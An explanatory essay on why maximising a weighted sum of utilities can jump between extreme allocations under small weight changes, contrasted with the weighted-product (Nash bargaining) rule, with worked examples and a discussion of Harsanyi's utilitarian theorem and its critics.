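# Why maximising a weighted sum of utilities can jump between extremes

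## Utilities, feasible outcomes and two ways of combining them

A group that has to make one choice for several people needs a rule for combining their interests. The best-known rule scores how good each outcome is for each person, multiplies each score by that person's weight, and selects the outcome with the highest total. Another rule raises each score to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results together, and selects the outcome with the highest product. As long as everybody has a positive weight, neither rule wastes anything that somebody could use. The rules differ most in how they respond to small changes, which is simplest to see when dividing money.

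Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to divide and both value money linearly, with each dollar worth one unit of utility to whoever receives it. If Alice's weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, maximising the weighted sum gives Alice the whole $100, and swapping the weights gives it all to Bob. Maximising the weighted product gives Alice $51 and Bob $49, and swapping the weights gives Alice $49 and Bob $51.

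Some writers use the term *thrashing* for a large jump in individual utilities caused by a small change in the weights or in the available trade-offs, such as Alice's fall from $100 to nothing. Whether thrashing is a defect depends partly on what the utilities measure.

### What a utility measures

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a stakeholder, on a scale that ranks lotteries by their expected value. A stakeholder is any person, group or moral theory whose utility enters the rule. (Moral theories are on the list because someone who is unsure which theory is right can use the same rules to divide time or money among them.)

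The definition uses lotteries because a ranking alone doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but Bangkok could be nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 if we set Amsterdam's at 0 and Cardiff's at 1.

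The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, though, much as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we instead assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok gets 4, and these numbers describe exactly the same preferences. In general, if *u* is a correct utility scale for someone, so is *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*.

"Alice values money linearly" is therefore a statement about risk, meaning that she is indifferent between $50 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. The utilities of two people also have no common unit until somebody supplies one. Two travellers could agree about every lottery over the three cities even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives, and their choices would never reveal the difference. Counting a dollar as one unit for both Alice and Bob is therefore an assumption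 added to the theory of utility. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on rules of this kind, makes such an assumption explicitly and limits it to small problems where the context provides a common measure, such as the distance from each person's home to a new public facility or the amount of a vitamin each person gets from a basket of fruit. Moulin concedes that a taste for cake or for art has no common scale.

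### The feasible set and its frontier

The feasible set contains all the combinations of utilities that the available choices can produce. For Alice and Bob, we can plot it on a graph with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. The possible divisions of the full $100 form a straight line from (100, 0), where Alice has everything, to (0, 100), where Bob does. If they may also leave some of the money undivided, the feasible set is the whole triangle between that line and the origin.

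The sloping edge of the triangle is the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible combinations from which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Alice and Bob can move by unanimous consent from a point inside the triangle but not from a point on this edge. Being on the frontier does not make an outcome fair, since (100, 0) is on it as well as (50, 50). Because the edge is straight, it is also a linear trade-off, meaning that each unit one stakeholder gains takes a constant amount from the other. The tips of the triangle are its corners, the feasible points that are not mixtures of other feasible points. The point (50, 50) is not a corner because it is an even mixture of (100, 0) and (0, 100).

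A feasible set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, so the straight line between any two feasible points stays inside the set. Sharing money gives a nearly convex set because money can be divided finely. Lotteries can make the set convex when goods are indivisible. A single concert ticket worth 1 to either person allows only the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a draw that gives Alice the ticket with probability *p* yields expected utilities of *p* and 1 − *p*. Varying *p* from 0 to 1 fills in the line between the two points. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash gave this reason for working with convex sets. He also required the set to be bounded and to include its edge, which guarantees that a best point exists.

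Straight frontiers therefore arise not only with money but wherever a lottery between two outcomes is the best a group can do. Other frontiers bulge outwards. If Alice and Bob each had utility equal to the square root of the dollars they received, the squares of their utilities would add up to 100, and the frontier would be a quarter circle of radius 10. Each additional unit of utility for Alice would then lower Bob's utility by more than the previous one did.

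The disagreement point is the point on the graph from which we measure each party's gains. It often represents the utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. If Alice and Bob both get zero utility without an agreement, their disagreement point is the origin.

### The two rules as formulas

Write *u*ᵢ for the utility of stakeholder *i*. The weighted sum selects the feasible point that maximises

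H = Σ φᵢuᵢ

and the weighted product selects the feasible point that maximises

G = Π uᵢ^ψᵢ

where Σ means "add over all stakeholders" and Π means "multiply over all stakeholders". The weights φᵢ are never negative and add up to 1, and so do the weights ψᵢ. For Alice and Bob, with utilities *a* and *b*, the formulas come to H = φ*a* + (1 − φ)*b* and G = *a*^ψ × *b*^(1 − ψ). With equal weights the weighted product is the Nash bargaining solution, which Nash proposed as the agreement that two rational and equally skilled bargainers would reach. Exponents may look like an odd place for weights. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an explainer from December 2025, makes them intuitive with a company whose owners hold different numbers of votes: an owner with three votes appears in the product three times, which is the same as raising that owner's utility to the third power.

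The product is easier to handle after taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log G = Σ ψᵢ log uᵢ

A logarithm always rises when its argument rises, so the point with the highest log G is also the point with the highest G. Maximising the weighted product is therefore the same as maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of the utilities. An extra unit of utility adds the same amount to H however much its owner already has, whereas its effect on G depends on the proportional gain. Going from 10 to 20 therefore adds as much to log G as going from 50 to 100.

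In Nash's own example, the sum and the product of the gains favour different trades. Bill and Jack have nine small possessions between them and no money, and Nash lists what each item is worth to each of them. In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60 and a total of 17. If Bill keeps the ball, the gains are 14 and 4. The total rises to 18, the most that any trade can achieve, but the product falls to 56.

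A total of 18 means something only if Bob's units and Jack's units are comparable. The arbitrary units and zero points of utility scales affect the two rules in opposite ways. The weighted sum depends on the units. If Alice has a weight of 0.6 and Bob 0.4 in the $100 example, recording Bob's utility in cents makes his numbers a hundred times larger, and the sum then gives him everything. To restore the old result, the weights would have to change to about 0.993 and 0.007. Each weight in H therefore reflects both how much a stakeholder matters and how that stakeholder's units are converted. Moving Bob's zero, by contrast, adds the same constant to H at every feasible point, so it does not change the choice.

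The weighted product, by contrast, depends on where each utility's zero is set but not on its units. Recording Bob's utility in cents multiplies G by the same factor everywhere, so the best division stays the same. But suppose the weights are equal and someone counts $50 of Bob's existing savings as part of his utility. The best division of the $100 then changes from $50 each to $75 for Alice and $25 for Bob.

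Utilities in the product must therefore be measured from a definite zero point, usually the disagreement point, and must not be negative. Two losses of 3 multiply to 9, while two gains of 2 multiply to 4, so maximising the product with equal weights would select the outcome that hurts both people. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that the bargaining version of the rule avoids this by first discarding every option that leaves anyone below the disagreement point. It is harder to set that point when there are many parties, who could split into factions, and the explainer leaves this problem open.

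The product's independence from units also has a drawback. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a post by the pseudonymous writer StrivingForLegibility, describes a pile of tokens that Bob can redeem for far more money than Alice can. Suppose there are 100 tokens, worth one cent each to Alice and $10 million each to Bob. If the two can divide only the tokens, the product with equal weights gives them 50 each, which leaves Alice with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. If Bob can also pay Alice, the feasible set grows. Bob redeems all the tokens for $1 billion, and the same rule with the same weights gives each of them $500 million. The gap between one cent and $10 million did not affect how the rule divided the tokens until the feasible set included payments.

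The two rules are nevertheless connected, and Nash's proof relies on the connection. If we choose units so that the equal-weight product is maximised at (1, 1), no feasible point has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the straight line from (1, 1) to it would lie inside the convex feasible set, and a short step along that line would raise the product above 1, contradicting the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. In those units, (1, 1) therefore also maximises the equal-weight sum, although other points may tie with it, as every other point on the frontier does when the frontier is straight.

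### Scores, shares and continuity

H and G are scores, not amounts that anyone receives. In the $100 case, lowering Alice's weight from 0.501 to 0.499 takes the highest possible weighted sum from 50.1 to 50 and back to 50.1, but Alice's own utility drops from 100 to 0. A remark that the weighted sum "is continuous" can therefore be true of the score but false of the money Alice receives, which is what the dispute over thrashing is about.

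For a fixed feasible set, a rule selects everyone's utilities for each choice of weights. The outcome is continuous at some weights if, for any tolerance, however small, there is a range of weights around them within which nobody's utility moves by more than that tolerance. Under the weighted product, Alice's share of the $100 changes by at most a cent if her weight changes by at most 0.0001. Under the weighted sum, no range around equal weights is narrow enough to keep her share that steady. At exactly equal weights, every full division of the money ties, so the rule needs a tie-breaker. Splitting the money evenly is a sensible one, but it only replaces a single jump of $100 with two jumps of $50.

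A small fee can also cause a jump, even when the weights stay fixed. If the weights are equal and whatever Bob receives is subject to a one per cent fee, maximising the weighted sum gives everything to Alice. Moving the fee to Alice's share switches the whole allocation to Bob.

Continuity alone does not make a rule good. A rule that gave Alice all the money whatever the weights were would be continuous, even though Bob would always get nothing.

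### Where the wording comes from

StrivingForLegibility introduced "thrashing" in this sense, along with the letters H and G, in posts on the forum LessWrong in August 2024. H stands for the economist John Harsanyi, whose theorem is the main argument for the weighted sum, and G stands for "geometric", because the weighted product is a weighted geometric mean. A single jump counts as thrashing, although the word suggests repeated movement back and forth. Repeated reversals occur only when the weights or the trade-offs fluctuate around a tie.

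The posts build on *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of essays by Scott Garrabrant (2022). Garrabrant uses the title as the name for a family of methods that tend to maximise the expected logarithm of some quantity instead of its expected value. The family includes Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, which sizes bets so that a gambler's wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run.

The mathematics of corners and jumps is much older than the terms now used for it. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947 for planning problems, relies on the fact that a linear score over a flat-sided convex set always has a maximum at a corner. It searches for the best plan by moving from corner to corner. Concern about jumps is nearly as old. In 1950 Nash wrote that the value of a game to each player should "depend continuously" on the numbers that describe the game.

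## How a weighted sum reaches a corner and then jumps

Maximising a weighted sum gives either Alice or Bob the whole $100 because a linear score always has a maximum at a corner, the same fact that the simplex method relies on. We can see this on the graph of their utilities.

### Sliding a line across the feasible set

The points at which φ*a* + (1 − φ)*b* equals a given score, say 40, form a straight line, called a contour of the weighted sum. Each score has its own contour, and the contours are all parallel because their slope, −φ/(1 − φ), depends only on the weights. Scores rise as we move up and to the right. To find the best feasible point, we slide a contour in that direction, without tilting it, until it is about to leave the feasible set. Any feasible point still on the contour has the highest achievable score.

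If the feasible set has straight sides, the contour normally touches it at a single corner. If the contour has the same slope as a side, it lies along that whole side, and every point there ties. It never touches only the middle of a side, because the score of a mixture is a weighted average. A lottery with a 30 per cent chance of one outcome and a 70 per cent chance of another scores 0.3 times the first outcome's score plus 0.7 times the second's, which can't be higher than both. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, turns this property into an axiom called "no benefit of randomization". It requires that if a bargaining rule selects an option when lotteries are unavailable, that option must still be among its selections when lotteries become available.

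Changing the weights tilts the contours, like slowly turning a ruler pressed against the outside of a polygon. For a while the ruler pivots on one corner, so the point of contact doesn't move. Then the ruler lies flat against a side, and the slightest further turn makes it pivot on the corner at the far end. The point of contact jumps the full length of the side, so a longer side means a larger jump.

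### Why a tie-breaker doesn't help

In the $100 example the frontier has a slope of −1. With a weight of 0.49 for Alice, the contours have a slope of about −0.96, so they are slightly flatter than the frontier and last touch it at Bob's end. With a weight of 0.51 they are slightly steeper, at about −1.04, and last touch it at Alice's end. At 0.50 they are parallel to it. The scores are as follows:

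| Alice's weight | All to Alice | $50 each | All to Bob | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 49 | 50 | 51 | All to Bob |
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Every division ties |
| 0.51 | 51 | 50 | 49 | All to Alice |

In this table, an even split never scores more than one point below the highest score. But the rule depends only on which score is highest, so a one-point lead moves as much money as a fifty-point lead.

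At 0.50 the formula does not pick a single outcome. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, mentions taking the midpoint of the tied outcomes, which here is $50 each. Peitler regards tie-breaking as a second-order principle that applies only after the main rule has narrowed the options.

No such principle can remove the jump, because it has an effect only at the tie. Suppose it gives Alice *x* dollars there. She gets nothing at any weight below 0.50 and $100 at any weight above it, so her share rises by *x* as her weight reaches 0.50 and by 100 − *x* as it moves past. These two amounts add up to $100, so at least one is $50 or more. An even split, which leaves two jumps of $50, therefore makes the larger jump as small as possible. Tossing a coin gives Alice and Bob the same expected amounts as an even split, but one of them still ends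 up with nothing.

With more people, the contours become flat surfaces instead of lines, and the same jump happens. If 100 people share the $100 and each has a weight of 1 per cent, all divisions tie. If we raise one person's weight to 1.01 per cent and lower the others equally to keep the total at 100 per cent, that person gets the whole $100.

### When the compromise is itself a corner

Maximising a weighted sum can also select a compromise between the extremes. Suppose Alice and Bob have three options, with utilities of (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10), and may also choose lotteries between them. The frontier now has two straight sides, which meet at (6, 6). If Alice's weight is φ and Bob's is 1 − φ, the three options score 10φ, 6 and 10(1 − φ). The compromise maximises the sum as long as neither of the other scores exceeds 6, which is the case for any φ between 0.4 and 0.6.

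Within that range, Alice's weight can rise from 0.41 to 0.59 without changing anyone's utility. At 0.6, (6, 6) ties with (10, 0) and with every lottery between them. Just above 0.6, Alice's utility rises from 6 to 10 and Bob's falls from 6 to 0. The unweighted total falls from 12 to 10, but Alice's greater weight makes up for the difference.

The weight at which two corners tie is the switching weight. We can find it by setting Alice's weighted gain equal to Bob's weighted loss, which gives

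φ* = Bob's loss / (Alice's gain + Bob's loss)

Moving from (6, 6) to (10, 0) gives Alice 4 more and Bob 6 less, so the switching weight is 6/(4 + 6) = 0.6. Moving from (0, 10) to (6, 6) gives her 6 more and him 4 less, so the weight is 4/(6 + 4) = 0.4. For the $100, it is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5.

Each corner is therefore best over a range of weights, while a point partway along a side is best at only one weight, where it ties with both ends. For example, an even lottery between (6, 6) and (10, 0) has expected utilities of (8, 3). Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of bargaining between agents who cannot communicate, notes that every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum. This is true of (8, 3), which scores 6 when φ is 0.6, the highest score possible at that weight. But every other point on that side also scores 6. If Alice and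 Bob agreed on (8, 3) by some other method, we could find weights consistent with their agreement, but we could not recover it from those weights alone.

A compromise can also lose at every weight. If (4, 4) replaces (6, 6) and lotteries are unavailable, the compromise is still on the Pareto frontier, because each extreme is worse for one person. But its score is always 4, while the better extreme always scores at least 5. As Alice's weight passes 0.5, the outcome jumps from (0, 10) to (10, 0), even though a compromise is available. If lotteries were available, an even chance of each extreme would give both people an expected utility of 5, and (4, 4) would no longer be on the frontier.

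### Weights, exchange rates and units

A jump can also occur while the weights stay fixed, as it did with the one per cent fee on the $100. In the three-option example, the outcome changes from the compromise to Alice's best option when

φ × Alice's gain > (1 − φ) × Bob's loss

and a change to any of the numbers in this inequality can reverse it. Suppose Alice's weight starts at 0.59, just below the switching weight, so that (6, 6) is best. Each of the following changes, made on its own, then leads to the same switch:

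| Change | Score of the compromise | Score of Alice's best option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.90 |
| Alice's weight rises to 0.61 | 6.00 | 6.10 |
| Alice's best option improves from (10, 0) to (10.2, 0) | 6.00 | 6.02 |
| All of Alice's utilities are 5 per cent larger | 6.18 | 6.20 |

Before Alice's best option improves, Bob loses 1.5 units for each unit she gains by leaving the compromise. After it improves by 0.2 units, he loses about 1.43. That small improvement is enough to move the choice from the compromise to Alice's best option, so Bob loses all 6 of his units.

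Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by 1.05 may only change the unit, like recording Bob's utility in cents, but the rule still switches unless we adjust her weight to compensate.

One of the examples that Kıbrıs works through shows how hard it can be to tell a changed exchange rate from a changed unit. The European Union and a country that wants to join it are negotiating a tariff *t*, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union until it joins. If the Union's utility is 1 − *t* and the country's is *t*, the two always add up to 1, so with equal weights every tariff ties. Kıbrıs then doubles the Union's utility to 2(1 − *t*). The total becomes 2 − *t*, which is highest when the tariff is zero, and the country gets no more than it would have got without an agreement. Doubling is far more than the example needs. Multiplying the Union's utility by 1.01 would also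 bring the tariff down to zero, and multiplying it by 0.99 would push it up to the maximum. (The weighted product with equal weights keeps the tariff at one half in all these cases.)

The doubled numbers could mean that a lower tariff matters twice as much to the Union as a higher one does to the country, or they could just reflect a different unit. The weighted sum gives the same answer either way.

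Putting everyone's utilities on a standard scale would stop the choice of units from affecting the result. Peitler defends relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's utility at 0 for the disagreement point and 1 for that person's best feasible option before adding. Multiplying Alice's utilities by 1.05 then has no effect, because the rescaling cancels it. Jumps with other causes remain. If the disagreement point is (0, 0) and Alice's weight is 0.59, the compromise is still chosen when her best option improves from 10 to 10.2, but not when it improves to 10.3.

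The choice of standard scale can decide which corner wins. Another proposal is to scale utilities so that everyone's have the same variance across the possible outcomes. Treutlein gives an example with two parties who would get (0, 0) without a compromise. After this scaling, the outcome with the highest total is worth (−1, 3) on the original scales, so the first party would do better without a compromise. Peitler's definition of relative utilitarianism rules out such cases by considering only options that leave nobody below the disagreement point.

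### Curved frontiers

A frontier that bulges outwards everywhere has no straight stretches, so a contour can touch it at only one point and there are no ties. As the contour turns, the point of contact moves smoothly along the frontier, as it does when a ruler is turned around the rim of a dinner plate. If the bulge is very slight, the point moves fast.

We can measure this with the family of frontiers

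u₁^*q* + u₂^*q* = 1

where *q* is greater than 1. Such a frontier arises when two people divide a fixed amount of money and each person's utility is their fraction of it raised to the power 1/*q*. If *q* is 2, the frontier is the quarter circle that square-root utilities produce. As *q* falls towards 1, utility becomes closer to linear and the frontier becomes closer to a straight line.

At the best point, the frontier and the contour have the same slope. The slope of the frontier is −(u₁/u₂)^(*q* − 1), and the slope of the contour is −φ₁/φ₂. Setting them equal and solving for the ratio of utilities gives

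u₁/u₂ = (φ₁/φ₂)^(1/(*q* − 1))

For a quarter circle the exponent is 1, so the utilities are in the same ratio as the weights. When *q* is 1.1 the exponent is 10, and a 1 per cent change in the ratio of the weights changes the ratio of the utilities by about 10 per cent. With equal weights, Alice and Bob each have a utility of 0.53. If Alice's weight is 0.55 and Bob's is 0.45, the ratio of the weights is about 1.22 and its tenth power is about 7.4, so Alice's utility is 0.91 and Bob's is 0.12.

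The next table applies this to dividing $100. The middle columns use weights of 0.55 for Alice and 0.45 for Bob, and the last column shows how much Alice's weight must change for her share to rise from $10 to $90.

| *q* | Ratio of Alice's utility to Bob's | Alice's money | Weights that take Alice from $10 to $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | $60 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | $65 | 0.325 to 0.675 |
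| 1.1 | 7.4 | $90 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 1.01 | over 500 million | $100, to the nearest cent | 0.495 to 0.505 |

None of these frontiers produces a true jump, because we can always keep the change in Alice's share below a cent by making the change in her weight small enough. In the last row, however, the change in weight must be very small, and someone who could estimate weights only to the nearest hundredth would hardly notice the difference from a straight line. Proving that a rule is continuous therefore does little to show how steady its results will be in use, unless the proof also bounds how steep the response can get.

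Only one of two people needs to have diminishing returns for the frontier to be curved. In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and both can spend them on either person's interests. Alice's utility is the total amount spent on her. Bob gains √(2*x*) from whatever amount *x* Alice spends on him, and gains in the same way from what he spends on himself. Maximising the weighted sum with equal weights means spending half a unit from each supply on Bob, which gives Alice 14 and Bob 2. If Alice's weight falls to 0.49, she gets about 13.92 and Bob gets about 2.08. The outcome is lopsided, but it changes gradually with the weights, because each additional unit of utility for Bob takes more of the resource than the last.

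### Why the best score doesn't jump

Alice's share can jump while the highest possible score changes smoothly, and a general theorem explains how the two fit together. Cotrina, Fierro and López (2026), in *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping*, study extensions of this theorem, which is known as Berge's maximum theorem after the mathematician Claude Berge. It applies to any problem in which we choose the best option from a feasible set while some background quantity, such as a weight or a price, varies. The score must depend continuously on both the option and the background quantity. The feasible set must be bounded, include its edge, and itself change only gradually. The theorem then guarantees two things:

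- The best score changes continuously.
- The set of best options is "upper semicontinuous". If we draw a margin of any width around all the options that are best at a given weight, then every option that is best at a sufficiently close weight lies inside that margin.

The theorem guarantees that the best options near a tie are close to options that are best at the tie, but it allows other options to drop out of the best set suddenly as we move away from the tie. In the $100 example, every option on the frontier is best at equal weights. At a weight of 0.501 the only best option is to give Alice everything, and at 0.499 it is to give Bob everything. These options are at opposite ends of the frontier, but both satisfy the theorem because both lie on it. An even split is also best at 0.50, but no option near it is best at 0.499 or 0.501.

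So a jump can happen only at a weight where options tie for best. If only one option is best at some weight, then however narrow a margin we draw around it, the best options at weights close enough to that one fall inside the margin. Outward-curving frontiers rule out jumps because they have only one best option at each weight. The weighted product also has a single best point on any convex feasible set, as long as everyone's weight is positive and everyone can gain something at once.

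We can also locate the jumps by plotting the best score against Alice's weight. For the $100, the graph is a V that falls from 100 to 50 as her weight rises from 0 to 0.5, then rises back to 100. Away from a tie, the slope equals Alice's utility minus Bob's, so it is −100 on the left, where Bob has everything, and 100 on the right, where Alice does. The score has no gap at the bottom of the V, but its slope changes abruptly there because the allocation jumps. In the three-option example, the graph falls from 10 to 6, stays level between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and rises back to 10, with a bend at each of the two switching weights.

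The theorem covers gradual changes in the options as well as in the weights, so it applies to all the causes of jumps described above. When Alice's best option improves from 10 to 10.2, the best score rises only from 6 to about 6.02. The theorem doesn't cover sudden changes. If an option disappears, for example, the best score may drop sharply too.

These distinctions matter because nobody knows weights and utilities exactly. Cotrina and colleagues list the usual sources of inaccuracy in optimisation, including forecasts, measurement errors and rounding, and conclude that people who rely on an approximate solution need to know how stable it is. If one analyst sets Alice's weight at 0.499 and another sets it at 0.501, they will report the same best score but make opposite recommendations, so matching scores don't show that the recommendations match.

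### The same jump in shopping and engineering

In consumer theory, this behaviour arises with perfect substitutes, which are goods that a buyer regards as completely interchangeable. Suppose somebody has $100 to spend on two brands of rice and cares only about the number of bags. If brand A costs $1.00 a bag and brand B costs $1.01, the best purchase is 100 bags of A and none of B. If the prices are swapped, the best purchase is 100 bags of B and none of A. If the prices are equal, every way of splitting the $100 is equally good. Demand for either brand therefore drops suddenly to zero when its price rises above the other's.

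The two problems have the same diagram. The combinations the buyer can just afford form a straight budget line, like the Pareto frontier for the $100, and the combinations the buyer likes equally form parallel straight lines, like the contours of the weighted sum. Most pairs of goods are not perfect substitutes, and people usually prefer some of each to a lot of one. For such goods, the lines of equal preference curve towards the origin and can touch the budget line in the middle, as the contours of the weighted product do. The comparison with shopping is limited because switching from Bob to Alice costs Bob $100, while switching brands costs the buyer almost nothing.

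In engineering, the difficulty is finding the full range of possible compromises. Someone designing a bridge to be both light and stiff, for example, may want to see that range before choosing a design. A common method is to combine the objectives into a weighted sum, find the best design, and repeat this with many different weights. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, examined why this method often misses large parts of the frontier.

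One reason is that a weighted sum reaches every part of the frontier only if the frontier is convex. Where the frontier bends inwards, no weight gives the designs there the highest sum, as with the (4, 4) option above. Lotteries don't help here, because tossing a coin between a light bridge and a stiff one doesn't produce a bridge that is moderately light and moderately stiff.

The other reason, which applies even to convex frontiers, is that evenly spaced weights tend to produce unevenly spaced designs. Das and Dennis traced this to how each weight relates to the slope of the frontier at the point it selects. If the slope barely changes along a long stretch, only a narrow range of weights selects points on it, and a search in regular steps may miss them. Many weights select the same point where the slope changes sharply, as at a corner. In the three-option example, weights of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9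 and 1 for Alice all return (10, 0), so three of those four calculations are redundant. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches* (2024) compares systematic and random ways of choosing weights, with the aim of avoiding such repetition.

On the nearly flat frontier with *q* = 1.1, evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced divisions of the $100. If we raise Alice's weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, only the even split at a weight of 0.5 gives her between $2 and $98. At 0.4 she gets about $1, and at 0.6 about $99. To give her $50, $60, $70, $80 and $90, we would need weights of about 0.500, 0.509, 0.519, 0.531 and 0.550 respectively.

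## The case for keeping the weighted sum

Defenders of the weighted sum accept that it can jump between extremes but don't see this as a reason to replace it. Their main argument is Harsanyi's theorem, published in 1955. Its premises concern lotteries and unanimous agreement, and none of them assumes that utilities should be added, but any group ranking that satisfies them must order options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

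### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians had long held that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. They credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it, and they restate the theorem with very little mathematics. It has three premises:

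- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

The last premise is the ex ante Pareto principle, called "ex ante" because it compares lotteries before anyone knows how they turn out. The axioms in the first two premises require a ranking of lotteries to be complete and transitive. They also require independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is better. The remaining axiom, usually called continuity, requires that if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is better than the second and some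 other mixture is worse. Continuity in this sense concerns rankings of lotteries and does not rule out jumps in what people receive.

In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, two people, Ann and Bob, each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. On the group's scale, a banana for each is worth 1 and a coconut for each is worth 0. The task is to find *x*, the group's value for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

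1. Let *w* be the group's value for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and let *v* be its value for the reverse.
2. For Ann, an apple is exactly as good as a lottery with a chance *a* of a banana and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the Pareto principle makes the apple and the lottery equally good for the group. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob are therefore worth *aw*. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob are worth *sv*.
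3. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. The Pareto principle therefore makes the tosses equally good for the group.
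4. The first toss is worth *x*/2 and the second is worth (*aw* + *sv*)/2, so *x* = *aw* + *sv*.

The group's value is therefore a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities, with weights *w* and *v*. Setting *a* and *s* to 1 shows that the weights add up to 1. For example, if Ann's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, an outcome where Ann's apple is worth 0.8 to her and Bob's strawberry is worth 0.5 to him is worth 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68 to the group.

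The jump also follows from the premises without any algebra. Suppose a group ranks giving Alice the whole $100 slightly above giving it all to Bob. By independence, it must rank giving Alice everything above any lottery between the two. Because Alice and Bob value money linearly, an even chance of $100 is as good for each of them as $50 for certain. The Pareto principle then requires the group to rank $50 each equal to the even lottery, and so below giving Alice everything. The same reasoning covers every other way of sharing the money. If the group comes to favour Bob slightly instead, it must give him everything. To avoid the jump, we have to reject one of the premises, most often independence, or deny that Alice and Bob value money linearly.

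The theorem does not determine the weights. In their survey chapter *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato point out that Harsanyi at first acknowledged this and allowed the weights to vary from one observer to another. Two observers whose weights differ only slightly could therefore satisfy every premise and still recommend opposite divisions of the $100.

The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, which is reasonable for a coin toss but not for a horse race. If Ann and Bob hold different beliefs, Ann's utilities are multiplied by her probabilities and Bob's by his, and no single set of group probabilities can replace both. Mongin and Pivato show that the premises then contradict each other unless the two people have the same utilities or disagree about every pair of prospects. Harsanyi's argument is therefore most secure when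 the odds are known.

### Whether the sum measures well-being

Harsanyi thought the theorem supported utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that its utilities represent how people rank lotteries and may not measure how well off they are.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the objection with two outcomes. In the first, two people have five units of well-being each, and in the second, one has ten and the other has none. If utility equals well-being, the outcomes tie. If utility is the square root of well-being, total utility is about 4.47 in the first outcome and 3.16 in the second. The theorem holds in both cases, but with the square root the group is following prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off.

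A person's utilities represent how they rank lotteries, not necessarily how strongly they feel about the outcomes. Mongin and Pivato consider someone who prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to $500 for certain. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $1,000, this person's utility for $500 might be 0.4. The first $500 then adds 0.4 and the second adds 0.6, which seems to mean that the second matters more. But if we replace the expected utility of every lottery with its square root, the ranking of lotteries stays the same, and now the first $500 adds about 0.63 and the second about 0.37. The original numbers are more convenient because we can average them to evaluate a lottery, but this isn't evidence that they measure satisfaction.

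The economist John Weymark stated Sen's objection formally. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that the objection became better known after Weymark surveyed the debate in 1991, and that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse it without examining it further. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed out, but he did not accept Broome and Risse's proposal as a sufficient answer.

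Greaves (2016), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" had a precise enough meaning for Sen's objection to work. Suppose someone moving cubic boxes asks whether a box that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves suggests that, before decision theory, it was similarly unsettled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice another. If so, Harsanyi could make "well-being" precise by adopting the scale that lotteries provide, and utilitarianism would be true on that meaning. Greaves grants a separate objection, that Harsanyi's theorem supports only a *weighted* total of well-being.

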